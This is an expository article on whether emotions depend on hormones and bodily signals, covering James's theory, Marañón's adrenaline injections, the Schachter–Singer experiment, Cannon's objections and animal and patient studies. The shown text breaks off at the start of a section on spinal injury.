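# Emotion, hormones and the body: whether emotions can exist apart from their biology

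## What it means for an emotion to depend on hormones

Emotions such as fear, anger and affection involve the body as well as the brain. When a person is frightened, the heart beats faster, the skin turns pale, and the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, release the hormones adrenaline and cortisol into the blood. Other hormones rise and fall with puberty, childbirth and the menstrual cycle, and moods sometimes change with them. Many people conclude that emotions are "just hormones". Some also say that a being without hormones, or without a living body, could have no emotions. Physiologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over versions of this idea since the nineteenth century.

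The claim that an emotion depends on hormones can mean several things. The weakest version is that hormones help cause emotions, which hardly anyone disputes. Stronger versions are that no emotion occurs without a hormone, that a rush of adrenaline is enough by itself to make a person afraid, or that fear is nothing more than a certain chemistry of the blood. The weakest version could be true even if all the stronger ones were false. Dependence can also be causal or constitutive. A candle flame depends causally on wax, which keeps it burning, though oil or gas would do as well. A triangle depends constitutively on its three sides, because having them is part of being a triangle. People who say that emotions are "just hormones" tend to start from evidence of causal dependence and end with a claim about what emotions are.

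### Emotions, feelings and chemical messengers

Scientists have no agreed definition of emotion. A workable one is a state, such as fear or anger, that changes attention, body, motivation and behaviour together in response to something that matters to the creature. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or of the body's condition. An observer can collect evidence of a mouse's emotion by timing how long it freezes or measuring its pulse, but it is much harder to find out what the mouse feels, if it feels anything. A hormone could matter a great deal for the feeling and little for the rest of the emotion, or the other way round.

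The British physiologist Ernest Starling introduced the word "hormone" in 1905 for chemical messengers that travel in the bloodstream from the organ that makes them to the organ they affect. Zup, Park and Dominguez (2022), in *Intersection of Hormones and Neuropeptides in the Brain*, note that the definition has hardly changed since. A hormone reaches almost every part of the body, but it acts only on cells that carry its receptor, a protein it binds to.

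Nerve cells also use chemicals to affect one another, and most of these don't travel through the blood. Bechtel (2022), in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*, sorts them by what they do. Fast neurotransmitters, mainly glutamate and GABA, cross the narrow gap between two nerve cells and open or close channels in the receiving cell, changing the current there. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin come from a few small clusters of cells but spread widely, and can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that drift beyond the gap and can alter which genes a distant cell uses. Most act more slowly than the other chemicals.

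Terms such as "hormone" and "neuropeptide" describe a molecule's role, and one molecule can have more than one. Physiologists first classed oxytocin and vasopressin as hormones, and only later recognised that nerve cells also use them as signals within the brain. The review *Endocrine cybernetics* calls a peptide a hormone when it enters the circulation, and a neuropeptide when it acts inside the nervous system or at short range. Noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of adrenaline, likewise comes from both the adrenal gland and cells in the brainstem. So evidence that an emotion needs oxytocin in the brain is not by itself evidence that it needs a hormone. A molecule's effect also depends on the cell it acts on. Bechtel points out that whether a transmitter excites or inhibits a cell depends on the cell's receptors and its condition at the time.

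### The course of a fright

Suppose a walker in a wood sees a dark shape move. Krugers and Joëls (2025), in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, describe how areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, first process the sight of a possible threat. The resulting activity converges on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls much of the body's internal chemistry.

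The first signal to the adrenal glands travels by nerve. *Chronic Subordinate Colony Housing Paradigm*, a study of stress in mice, describes how signals run from the spinal cord along the splanchnic nerve to the gland's core, the adrenal medulla, which releases adrenaline into the blood within seconds. Other sympathetic nerves reach nearly every organ directly and release noradrenaline there. The heart therefore speeds up in response to both noradrenaline from its nerves and adrenaline from the blood. Adrenaline also makes the liver release glucose, which supplies energy for running or fighting.

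Cortisol release depends on a longer chain of signals. The hypothalamus releases a hormone that acts on the pituitary gland just below it, the pituitary releases a second hormone into the general circulation, and that hormone prompts the outer layer of the adrenals to make cortisol. *The Role of Chronic Stress as a Trigger for the Alzheimer Disease Continuum* puts the timescale of this chain at 10 to 15 minutes. The walker may have recognised the shape as a deer by then.

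Both hormones in turn affect the brain, but by different routes. Cortisol passes easily from the blood into the brain and binds to receptors in several regions, including the amygdala, which helps to detect threats, and the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. Adrenaline dissolves in water and hardly crosses the barrier between blood and brain. It appears to act mainly through the vagus nerve, in which about 80 per cent of the fibres carry signals towards the brain. According to *A vagal route to memory*, adrenaline in the body excites vagal fibres, which connect in the brainstem to the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. That region then sends noradrenaline to the amygdala, the hippocampus and the cortex. *Molecular pathways underlying sympathetic autonomic overshooting leading to fear and traumatic memories* describes some of the evidence. Injecting adrenaline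 into the abdomen increases the firing of the vagus nerve, and drugs that block adrenaline's receptors can prevent the increase. Adrenaline may also affect the brain through the extra glucose in the blood.

The effects on thought and behaviour come in two waves. Krugers and Joëls report that in the first 15 minutes, people and animals become vigilant, attend to whatever stands out and rely on simple habits. Noradrenaline and neuropeptides cause much of this, together with a rapid action of cortisol (in rodents, its counterpart corticosterone). More than an hour later, slower effects of cortisol on gene activity reduce emotional processing and favour planning and memory for the context of the event. These effects can last for hours after the hormone has returned to its usual level.

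The walker's brain had begun to treat the shape as a threat before the adrenals responded, so the fright was not "just hormones" in the sense of being started by the new adrenaline and cortisol. Those hormones may well explain part of how long the fright lasts and how well the walker remembers it. Hormones present before the encounter could have affected how the fright began, since some cortisol is always in the blood and a history of stress changes how the brain responds to the next scare.

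### William James on the felt body

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), two decades before Starling coined the word "hormone", the American psychologist William James made a much stronger claim about emotion and the body. James thought that the sight of a bear sets off trembling directly, whereas the common-sense view is that we tremble because we feel afraid. He wrote of such bodily changes that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". On this view, the felt pounding of the heart is part of the fear, not its cause. James used "emotion" for what is here called a feeling, so his thesis is mainly about conscious experience.

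James wrote that "a purely disembodied human emotion is a nonentity." His central argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong fear without any of its bodily sensations, such as the quick heartbeat, shallow breath, weak limbs, gooseflesh and stirring in the gut. He could find nothing left except a cold judgement. In his account, rage without a flushed face and clenched teeth was only a judgement that somebody deserved punishment, and grief without tears was only the recognition that things had gone badly.

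James limited his claim to human emotion. He declined to call disembodied emotion a contradiction, and allowed that pure spirits, if there are any, might not be limited to cold intellectual lives. His thesis also covered only the "standard" emotions, those with a distinct bodily expression. He set aside the pleasure of solving a problem or hearing a chord, and later argued that such states are closer to judgements unless they involve a bodily response.

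It is unclear how much the subtraction proves, because it removes more than sensations from the organs. James's list for rage includes the "impulse to vigorous action", and a state with no urge to act lacks part of what makes it rage, whether or not the person can feel a heartbeat. People may also be unable to imagine fear without a body because they have never felt fear without one. James saw that introspection would not settle the matter and proposed finding a patient who had no bodily sensation, inside or out, but whose intellect was intact. If such a patient still felt strong emotion, the theory would be false.

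A German physician, Strümpell, had already described a case of roughly this kind, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame when he soiled his bed, and grief that he could no longer taste a favourite dish. When James wrote to ask for more detail, Strümpell answered that the boy had also been angry, had often quarrelled with the attendants and had feared punishment. James replied that Strümpell had seen only outward signs and had never asked the boy what he felt. The reply is fair, but it means that only a patient's own report, and no amount of behaviour, could count against the theory. The physiologist Walter Cannon later attacked the theory with evidence about the signals that pass between the organs and the brain.

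Under James's thesis, a hormone matters to an emotion only through the changes it makes in the body and the person's awareness of them. If sympathetic nerves made the heart race without any adrenaline, and the person felt it race, James would have had no reason to deny that the person was afraid.

### Three senses of "separable"

The question of whether an emotion is separable from a hormone includes at least three questions. The first is whether an adult animal can have the emotion while the hormone is absent or blocked. The second is whether the animal could have grown up able to have the emotion if the hormone had never acted on it. The third is whether the hormone is part of what the emotion is. If the hormone is not part of what fear is, for example, then a creature with a quite different chemistry could in principle be afraid.

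The body may need a hormone during development but not need it for the same purpose in adulthood. *Embryonic osteocalcin signaling determines lifelong adrenal steroidogenesis and homeostasis in the mouse* (Yadav, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports that osteocalcin, a hormone made by bone cells, acts in the embryo to determine how many hormone-producing cells the adrenal glands will contain in adulthood. Osteocalcin did not govern the glands' growth this way after birth. An experimenter who studied only adults could easily miss this early dependence, and one who studied only animals that had lacked the hormone from conception could wrongly conclude that adults still need it for this purpose.

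Evidence about whether an emotion now depends on a hormone can more easily show that the hormone is not part of the emotion than that it is. If adrenaline were part of what fear is, nothing without adrenaline could be afraid, so a single clear case of fear without it would refute the claim. But if fear disappeared every time an experimenter removed adrenaline, the hormone might be part of fear, or it might only sustain fear, as wax sustains a candle flame. Deciding between these requires a view of what makes a state fear. Philosophers disagree about this, with some defining fear by its causes and effects and others tying it to living matter. Even the single clear case requires agreement that what remains is fear, and James and Strümpell could not agree on that point.

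### Why an emergent emotion can still depend on biology

A common alternative to "just hormones" is to say that emotion *emerges* from the activity of the brain and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. Philosophers don't use the word to mean, as people sometimes assume, that emotion is independent of its biology. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust that compose it, but it doesn't need any particular grain of dust, and a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing particle physics.

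In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two senses of "emergence". A property of a whole is weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, although it may still follow from them. The standard example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few rules about their neighbours. Some small patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. The rules don't mention gliders or movement, but anyone who knows the rules and the starting position can work out, cell by cell, that a glider will move.

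A strongly emergent property could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of a system's parts and their arrangement. Chalmers thinks conscious experience is the only clear case. One argument for this is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Another is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is at least coherent. Many philosophers reject these arguments. The dispute matters because, according to Wilson (2024) in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical, but strong emergence is not.

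Neither weak nor strong emergence would make emotion independent of the body. A glider in the Game of Life disappears if its cells do. Chalmers holds that, in the actual world, the state of a person's brain determines even their conscious experience as a matter of natural law, so a duplicate brain would have a duplicate experience. Fear could therefore easily be both emergent and dependent on biology. Calling it emergent doesn't settle whether something other than biology could also support it. An emotion, understood as a coordinated change in attention, body and behaviour, seems like something that could emerge weakly from biological cells and their organisation. The case for strong emergence, if there is one, concerns how the emotion feels.

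### What removing or adding a part can show

The classic way to find out what a hormone does is to remove it and then replace it. In the nineteenth century, Arnold Berthold found that castrated roosters lost the behaviour typical of roosters and regained it after he reimplanted testes. Zup and colleagues describe this as the first recognised experiment on hormones and behaviour. Loss of a behaviour after removal suggests that the hormone is necessary for it, at least under the conditions of the experiment. Recovery after replacement suggests that the hormone is sufficient, but only in an otherwise intact animal. A hormone may also be neither necessary nor sufficient and simply make a response stronger or weaker. This is called modulation, and it may be much of what hormones do to emotion.

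In *Epinephrine Released During Traumatic Events May Strengthen Contextual Fear Memory*, Oliveira, Martinho and colleagues (2018) used the same design to study fear. They compared normal mice with mice that lacked the enzyme that turns noradrenaline into adrenaline. Each mouse heard three tones in a chamber, and each tone ended with a shock to the feet. The mice without adrenaline froze as much as the normal mice during this training, but froze less a day later, back in the same chamber with no shocks. Injections of adrenaline made such mice freeze more in the later test than injections of salt water did, and the difference was still there after a month. Noradrenaline did not have this effect, and a drug that blocks one type of adrenaline receptor eliminated it. The researchers found the injected adrenaline in the liver but could not detect a rise in the hippocampus, the amygdala or the frontal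 lobe.

The mice did not need adrenaline to freeze when a shock came, but the hormone strengthened their later response to the place where they were shocked. The natural interpretation is that adrenaline helps to fix the memory, but the mice received injections before both training and testing, so some of the extra freezing may have come from the later dose. The groups were also small, mostly five to ten animals, and all the mice were male.

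Mice that have lacked a hormone all their lives may also have adapted to its absence. In these animals the adrenal glands held about twice the normal amount of noradrenaline. Biologists call it compensation when other parts take over some of the missing part's work, and redundancy when a second system could do the work all along. Either can make an important part look dispensable. *The role of osteocalcin in regulating the acute stress response* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that animals without adrenal glands still show an acute stress response, because osteocalcin, a hormone released by bone, inhibits the nerves that would otherwise calm the body. An experimenter who removed the adrenals and saw the heart still race might wrongly conclude that hormones play no part. However, two studies of mice without the osteocalcin gene found no significant metabolic or hormonal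 abnormalities. This may reflect compensation, or it may mean that the hormone matters less than its proponents think.

Removing a gland can mislead in a simpler way, because the gland may not be the only source of the hormone. Male song sparrows of the Pacific Northwest defend territories in spring, when their testosterone is high, and again in autumn, when there is very little of it in their blood. Castration does not reduce their aggression in autumn, but Wingfield, Wacker and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Derived Steroids, Behavior and Endocrine Conflicts Across Life History Stages in Birds*, report that a drug that stops the body from making oestrogen does reduce it. The birds' brains can make sex steroids themselves, partly from an inactive substance in the blood. Autumn aggression therefore still seems to depend on sex steroids, which castration alone would not have shown.

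Removing brain tissue raises similar problems. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, compare permanent damage with temporary silencing in the auditory cortex. After permanent damage, an animal may relearn a task or solve it with other circuits, which makes the lost area seem less important than it was. The damage can also make the area seem more important than it was, by cutting fibres that pass through it or causing connected regions to waste away. Temporary silencing leaves less time for adaptation and so gives a better picture of what an area normally contributes, though an animal may still be able to manage without that contribution. A good recovery may also mean that the area's role was permissive, meaning that other circuits needed its background activity to work but it did not supply the information that guided the behaviour. Similarly,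 a hormone may have to be present for an emotion to occur without determining which emotion it will be.

Adding a substance also has pitfalls. The dose can exceed anything the body would release, and the animal's brain is already responding to the situation. In the experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, the injection raised adrenaline in the blood to about sixty times its level in mice that received salt water, yet the treated mice froze no more than the others during the shocks, perhaps because the shocks left little room for an increase. By that measure, the extra adrenaline did not make the mice more afraid at the time. Unlike people given the same hormone, however, mice cannot report what they feel.

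## Adrenaline injections: whether a hormone can produce an emotion

The simplest way to test whether adrenaline alone can cause an emotion is to inject it into people and ask them how they feel. In the early twentieth century, physicians injected adrenaline for other reasons, as a drug and as a test for thyroid disease, and a few noticed that some patients became nervous or tearful although nothing had upset them.

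### Marañón's patients

The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón studied these reactions in 210 people, most of them ill. His paper first appeared in French in 1924 and was translated into Spanish as *Contribución al estudio de la acción emotiva de la adrenalina* (Marañón, 1981). It reports an emotional reaction in 62 of the 210, about 30 per cent. The other 148 had none, though many had a faster pulse, higher blood pressure, pallor or trembling.

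Even among the 62, the more common reaction was one Marañón called "cold". These patients noticed their trembling, pounding heart and tight chest, recognised them as signs of an emotion, and said that the emotion itself was missing. One felt "as if I were afraid", and another as if expecting a great joy. A third felt as if after a great fright, but reported being quite calm. Marañón doesn't give the exact split, but he describes the cold reactions as much more numerous than the full emotional ones.

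In the full reaction, the patient felt real distress, usually with tears and sobbing. It tended to start about a quarter of an hour after the injection and last only two or three minutes. Some patients thought of dead or absent relatives, and others cried without knowing why. Marañón could sometimes trigger the reaction by talking to the patient. Before her injection, a 21-year-old woman with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, calmly told him about her sister's illness and death two years earlier. After half a milligram of adrenaline, she felt an inner trembling "as if frightened". When he mentioned her sister again, she wept for four minutes.

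The size of the bodily response did not reliably predict the emotion. In one woman with an overactive thyroid, adrenaline raised the pulse from 88 to 108 and caused palpitations and strong trembling, but no emotion. Another woman, who had been in poor emotional health since her daughter's death, broke down in grief although her pulse rose only from 88 to 94. Marañón did find some relation between emotion and blood pressure. The clearest emotional reactions generally came in people whose pressure rose by 10 millimetres or more.

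The patient's condition beforehand mattered more. Healthy people reacted emotionally only if something had already upset them, such as an upcoming operation. Dentists saw the same thing when they gave frightened patients local anaesthetics containing adrenaline. Thyroid hormone also seemed to matter. None of ten patients with severe thyroid deficiency reacted emotionally, not even a former soldier who cried at the slightest thing in daily life. A young man who had felt nothing after his first injection reported an intense sensation, like the expectation of a great joy, when Marañón repeated it after a month of thyroid treatment.

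Marañón rightly warned that no conclusion could be drawn from his percentages. He had not chosen his patients to represent a wider population, and he had no comparison group who received an injection without adrenaline. The patients' descriptions are better evidence than the percentages. They show that a person can feel many of the bodily signs of fear, and recognize them as such, without being afraid.

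Marañón thought this refuted James's thesis that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes. A follower of James could answer that adrenaline doesn't reproduce everything the body does in fear. Marañón said the effects of adrenaline matched the bodily signs of emotion completely, but his list of those signs includes cries and startled movements that he did not find after the injections. He also kept part of James's idea. In his account, an emotion normally starts with a thought or perception, which the injections did not supply. This changes the body, and it becomes a full emotion when the brain senses those changes and joins them to the original thought.

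### The two-factor theory and its experiment

The American psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer noticed that Marañón's patients knew why their hearts were racing, because a doctor had just injected them. In their 1962 paper, *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State*, they asked what would happen to people who had the same symptoms but no explanation for them.

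Their answer became known as the two-factor theory. One factor is arousal, the general stirring-up of the body by the sympathetic nerves and adrenaline, which determines how intense the emotion is. The other is the person's interpretation of the situation, which determines whether the emotion is joy, anger or something else. Someone who notices arousal and cannot explain it will look for a cause and label the state accordingly, so the same dose of adrenaline could lead to happiness in cheerful company and anger in irritating company. Someone who already has an adequate explanation, such as having taken a drug, does not need an emotional one. Without arousal there should be no emotion, however good the reasons for it.

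Schachter and Singer told 184 male students that the study was about how a vitamin supplement affected eyesight. A doctor then injected each student with either half a milligram of adrenaline or a salt water placebo. The students who received adrenaline were in three groups. The informed group was told that their hands would shake, their hearts would pound and their faces would feel warm. The misinformed group was told that their feet would go numb, that they would itch and that they might get a slight headache. The uninformed group and the placebo group were told that the injection had no side effects.

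Each student then waited with an actor, a young man posing as another participant. In the euphoric version, the actor threw balls of paper at a wastebasket, flew paper aeroplanes and played with a hula hoop. In the angry version, both men filled in a long questionnaire with increasingly insulting questions about their families, and the actor complained more and more until he tore up his copy and walked out. Schachter and Singer left the misinformed group out of the angry version, so there were seven groups.

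Observers behind a one-way mirror scored how far each student joined in. A higher score meant more and wilder play in the euphoric version, and more agreement with the actor's complaints in the angry version. The students also rated how happy and how irritated they felt, each from 0 to 4. The self-report score is the happiness rating minus the irritation rating, so a lower score means a worse mood.

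| Actor | Group | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphoric | Adrenaline, informed | 0.98 | 12.72 |
| Euphoric | Adrenaline, uninformed | 1.78 | 18.28 |
| Euphoric | Adrenaline, misinformed | 1.90 | 22.56 |
| Euphoric | Placebo | 1.61 | 16.00 |
| Angry | Adrenaline, informed | 1.91 | −0.18 |
| Angry | Adrenaline, uninformed | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| Angry | Placebo | 1.63 | 0.79 |

As the theory predicts, the informed students caught less of the actor's mood than students who received the same drug without an accurate explanation of its effects. But because all these students received adrenaline, the comparison tests the effect of the explanation and provides little evidence about the effect of the hormone.

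The comparison with the placebo group tests the effect of adrenaline itself, and the results were weak. With the euphoric actor, the uninformed students rated their mood at 1.78 and the placebo group at 1.61, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither the uninformed nor the misinformed students played significantly more than the placebo group. With the angry actor, the uninformed students did act more angrily than the placebo group, which is the experiment's best evidence for an effect of adrenaline. But their mood ratings did not differ reliably from the placebo group's, and every group in the angry version reported more happiness than irritation. Schachter and Singer suggested that the students, who were earning extra marks for taking part, did not want to admit their annoyance to the experimenter.

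They had two further explanations for the weak results. Some uninformed students had guessed that the injection was causing their symptoms, and so were in effect informed. The placebo also didn't prevent a student's own nerves and glands from arousing him. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes the theory harder to test, because if natural arousal can explain any emotion in the placebo group, the comparison can hardly count against the theory.

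Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) quotes a letter from May 1962 in which Schachter complained that editors had marked results in four of the paper's tables as not significant when "nothing was tested". The letter concerns only those tables, so the blog goes too far in treating it as a verdict on the whole experiment. The blog's case is stronger on the follow-up that Schachter published with Ladd Wheeler in 1962. They gave people adrenaline, a placebo or the sedative chlorpromazine, and showed them a comic film. The adrenaline group seemed the most amused, but not significantly more than the placebo group. The clearer differences involved chlorpromazine, which acts on the brain and may have made people too drowsy to laugh. Schachter and Wheeler also conceded that the differences between adrenaline and placebo in the earlier experiment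 with Singer were of borderline significance at best.

Dror (2017), in *Deconstructing the "Two Factors"*, argues that the theory was remarkable more for making sympathetic arousal an essential part of every emotion than for its emphasis on interpretation. An experiment in which adrenaline slightly strengthened a few responses could not have established this constitutive dependence, even if all the results had been significant. The theory also never required adrenaline in particular, since the sympathetic nerves can arouse the body without it.

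### Unexplained arousal in later experiments

In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the euphoric half of the experiment. Students who received adrenaline and a misleading account of its effects were no more likely than a placebo group to come to share the actor's good mood. At a higher dose, they tended to feel worse. Christina Maslach reported a similar result the same year, using hypnosis instead of a drug. She suggested to hypnotized participants that their hearts would race and their breathing would quicken at a signal, and that they would forget why. They reported negative feelings whether the actor with them was cheerful or angry.

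If these results are right, people seem to dislike unexplained arousal, and the company they are in cannot turn it into just any emotion. Schachter and Singer objected to the procedures in both experiments, and neither copied theirs exactly. *Psychophysiological consequences of unexplained arousal* describes a later experiment with similar results, in which nine highly hypnotisable people experienced suggested arousal both with and without remembering its source. When they did not remember, they had more negative moods, stronger physical arousal and mistaken ideas about the cause. Nine people who could not be hypnotised served as controls. The groups were tiny, and a suggestion that one's heart will race may be slightly alarming in a way that an injection is not.

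Other experiments gave more support to Schachter and Singer. One research team gave 26 male students an individually adjusted dose of adrenaline or salt water, misled them about the symptoms and showed them film clips chosen to cause fear, anger or amusement. The adrenaline group reported stronger emotions overall and showed them more in their faces. They expressed more fear than the placebo group during the frightening films, but no more anger during the films meant to anger them. This is better evidence that adrenaline can strengthen an emotion than anything in the 1962 experiment, but it doesn't show that adrenaline can start one, because the films started the emotions.

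*Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal*, a 1994 study, used exercise to produce arousal. The researchers first brought positive, negative or neutral ideas to people's minds without drawing attention to them, then had the participants exercise or sit still. After a delay, when the exercise no longer seemed an obvious reason for feeling stirred up, people's ratings of their emotions reflected the ideas they had met earlier. Exercise has many effects besides releasing adrenaline, so the result supports the theory's account of interpretation more than any claim about the hormone.

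In 1983 Rainer Reisenzein reviewed two decades of such work and found adequate support for only one of the theory's main predictions, that arousal left over from another source can intensify an emotion when people mistake where the arousal came from. He found no convincing evidence that arousal is necessary for emotion, or that people ordinarily acquire an emotion by labelling arousal they can't explain. Textbooks have sometimes described the evidence more favourably. Macmillan's *Emotion*, a chapter for psychology students, cites Reisenzein's review to support its claim that "dozens of experiments" have replicated the discovery that people can experience the same stirred-up state as different emotions.

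Some of adrenaline's effect may be on how people rate their emotions and not on the emotions themselves. Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, point out that judging the strength of one's own emotion is difficult, and that people may use their heartbeat as a clue. A student given adrenaline might therefore call himself very angry because his heart is pounding, even though he is no angrier than anyone else. The facial expressions in the film experiment make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

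Reisenzein and Stephan also offer an explanation for the minority who do become emotional after an injection. The emotion is usually anxiety, which is more common in anxious people and in settings that already contain something to worry about. Reisenzein and Stephan propose that these people notice their heart suddenly pounding, take it as a sign that something is wrong, and become afraid. On this account, adrenaline causes fear much as a strange noise at night does, by giving the person something to be afraid of. This fits Marañón's observations fairly well, except for his patients who wept without knowing why.

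### Panic in people without a working amygdala

Some stronger interventions on the body do bring on fear, sometimes in people who rarely feel it. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The best-known patient with this damage, S.M., had shown no fear when she handled snakes or walked through a haunted house.

In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients, who were identical twins, to take a single breath of gas containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. The gas makes the blood more acidic and causes a brief but powerful feeling of suffocation. All three patients panicked, compared with three of twelve people without brain damage. The patients described their fear as real and intense, rather than a cold "as if" emotion, and S.M. had apparently felt nothing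 like it since childhood.

Carbon dioxide is not a hormone, and it reaches the brain directly, so this experiment cannot separate the body's signals from a chemical effect on brain cells. The same group therefore gave the twins injections of isoproterenol and of salt water (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Isoproterenol stimulates the heart much as adrenaline does but hardly enters the brain. It made both twins anxious, and one had a full panic attack. The other did not notice any shortness of breath, which may be part of the reason that twin did not panic.

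These patients complicate the conclusion that Marañón's cold reactions suggest. A bodily change can sometimes bring on genuine fear, even without an external danger or a working amygdala to detect one. This is closer to what James would have expected than the results of most adrenaline studies. But it doesn't rule out Reisenzein and Stephan's account, because a person without an amygdala can still think that she is suffocating or that her heart is failing, and be terrified by the thought. The experiments also don't show that stimulating the heart is enough. Of two people with the same genes and similar brain damage, only one panicked, and nine of the twelve comparison participants breathed the carbon dioxide without panicking.

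With only three patients, it is hard to say why they panicked more often than the others. The amygdala may normally help restrain this kind of panic, in which case losing it made them more vulnerable. If so, the effect of the same bodily change depends heavily on the person's brain.

### Blocking adrenaline's effects

The opposite test is to block adrenaline's effects on the body and see whether the emotion weakens. Beta-blockers such as propranolol occupy the beta-receptors, one family of receptors that adrenaline binds to, so the heart beats more slowly and less forcefully and the hands shake less. If feeling an emotion required these effects of adrenaline, people on beta-blockers should feel it less.

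Reisenzein and Stephan report that beta-blockers typically fail to reduce emotion in healthy volunteers, although they do help some anxious patients. The psychologists James Laird and Katherine Lacasse took the benefit to patients as support for William James's theory. Reisenzein and Stephan reply that the drugs mainly help people whose problem is the symptoms themselves, such as people with panic attacks and musicians with stage fright. A violinist who is afraid that her bow will shake has less to fear once her hand is steady, so the drug has removed a cause of her anxiety rather than a part of it.

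The results also depend on how researchers measure anxiety. Many questionnaires count palpitations, sweating and trembling along with worry and dread in one total. A drug that only slowed the heart would lower that total even if the person were as frightened as before. According to Reisenzein and Stephan, the benefits in the clinical studies were often confined to the bodily symptoms. A performer may be glad that her hands shake less, but this is not evidence that she felt less afraid.

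Beta-blockers are an imperfect test of adrenaline. They also block noradrenaline, and they leave alpha-receptors free to respond to both chemicals. Propranolol also enters the brain, so when it calms someone, its effect on the heart may not be the cause. These complications matter less when a beta-blocker doesn't reduce anxiety. If people whose hearts have been slowed still feel as afraid as others, then a strong response of the heart to adrenaline is not necessary for that fear, whatever else the drug does.

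Adrenaline is not enough to produce an emotion. Most of the people who received it, including many whose bodies responded strongly, did not become emotional, and those who did were usually ill, anxious or already upset. It can strengthen fear that has another cause, and in a susceptible person it may be the last thing needed to set fear off. The evidence that emotions can occur without adrenaline is good but less direct. Mice that could not make adrenaline still froze when they received a shock. Healthy people still have emotions when a drug blocks many of the hormone's effects, but none of these human experiments removed adrenaline from the blood completely.

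## Spinal injury, autonomic failure and paced hearts: what signals from the body contribute

A beta-blocker weakens only some of the body's responses to fear. Surgery, injury and disease can remove far more of them. If William James was right that a feeling is the awareness of bodily changes, a person or animal cut off from most of those changes should lose most of its feelings. In the 1920s the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon argued that animal experiments had already refuted this prediction.

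### Cannon's objections to James

Cannon's *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927) made five objections to James and to Carl Lange, a Danish physician who had traced emotion to changes in the blood vessels. The best known is that emotional behaviour survives when the internal organs lose their connection with the brain. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and the vagus nerves of dogs, so that no nerve linked the brain to the heart, lungs, stomach or liver. One strongly emotional dog still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as plainly as before. Cannon and two colleagues removed all the sympathetic nerves from cats and kept the animals healthy for many months. Excitement could no longer make their adrenal glands release adrenaline or their livers release sugar. When a dog barked at them, the cats still hissed, growled, laid back their ears, bared their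 teeth and raised a paw to strike, although their fur did not stand on end.

These animals are better evidence than the beta-blocker studies that angry and fearful behaviour can occur without a surge of adrenaline. They are much weaker evidence about feeling. Cannon admitted that there was "no real basis for either affirming or denying" that they felt anything. But he argued that the surgery had removed the sensations James and Lange considered essential, yet the animals behaved as emotionally as ever. A defender of James could say that the cats acted angry without feeling angry, much as James had answered Strümpell about the shoemaker's apprentice.

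Cannon also argued that the organs respond in much the same way in very different states. Fear and rage both speed up the heart, raise blood sugar, widen the pupils and release adrenaline. Suffocation and low blood sugar do the same, and fever and cold produce most of these changes. If feelings came from the organs, fear, rage and a chill should all feel much the same. This objection still has some force. Supporters of James answered that muscle tension might distinguish one emotion from another, and Schachter and Singer later proposed that the person's interpretation of the situation does so. *Feelings and the body* (a review of James's theory) examines a third answer, that emotions differ in their patterns of bodily response, which physiologists have tested since the early days of the field. Cannon's list was coarse, and two emotions could share every change on it but differ in timing or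 degree.

Cannon's objection that the organs are too insensitive has held up least well. He noted that nerves to the organs may contain only a tenth as many sensory fibres as motor fibres, and that surgeons could cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort. But the vagus carries mostly signals towards the brain, and many of these never reach awareness. The organs could therefore influence an emotion without being felt, whereas James thought the emotion was the feeling of bodily changes.

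The slowness of the organs is a more serious problem. Cannon reported that their smooth muscle takes from a quarter of a second to almost a second to begin contracting. The skin's sweat response takes about three seconds, and the stomach glands take about six minutes. People often reacted emotionally to pictures within 0.8 seconds, before most of these changes could have begun and sent signals back to the brain. The objection does not rule out a role for the muscles that move the limbs and face, which are much faster, or the possibility that slow changes in the organs could strengthen or prolong an emotion that had already started.

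Cannon's remaining objection, based mainly on Marañón's adrenaline injections, was that artificial arousal does not produce emotion. He also had evidence for a rival theory, in which the quality of an emotion comes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The neurologist Henry Head had described patients with damage near the thalamus on one side. Pinpricks, heat and even hymns could affect them far more strongly on one side of the body than on the other. Because the heart and gut cannot respond on only one side, Cannon concluded that the difference must arise in the brain. These cases show that the brain can change how strongly a person feels something without a matching change in the organs, but they leave open whether the organs contribute when the brain is intact.

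### Hohmann's interviews after spinal injury

Cannon needed subjects who could describe their feelings, and people with spinal cord injuries can. The spinal cord carries the brain's commands to the sympathetic nerves and sensation from most of the body back to the brain. A complete injury blocks both below the damaged point, so a person injured at the neck loses more than one injured at the waist. If James was right, higher injuries should weaken emotional feelings more.

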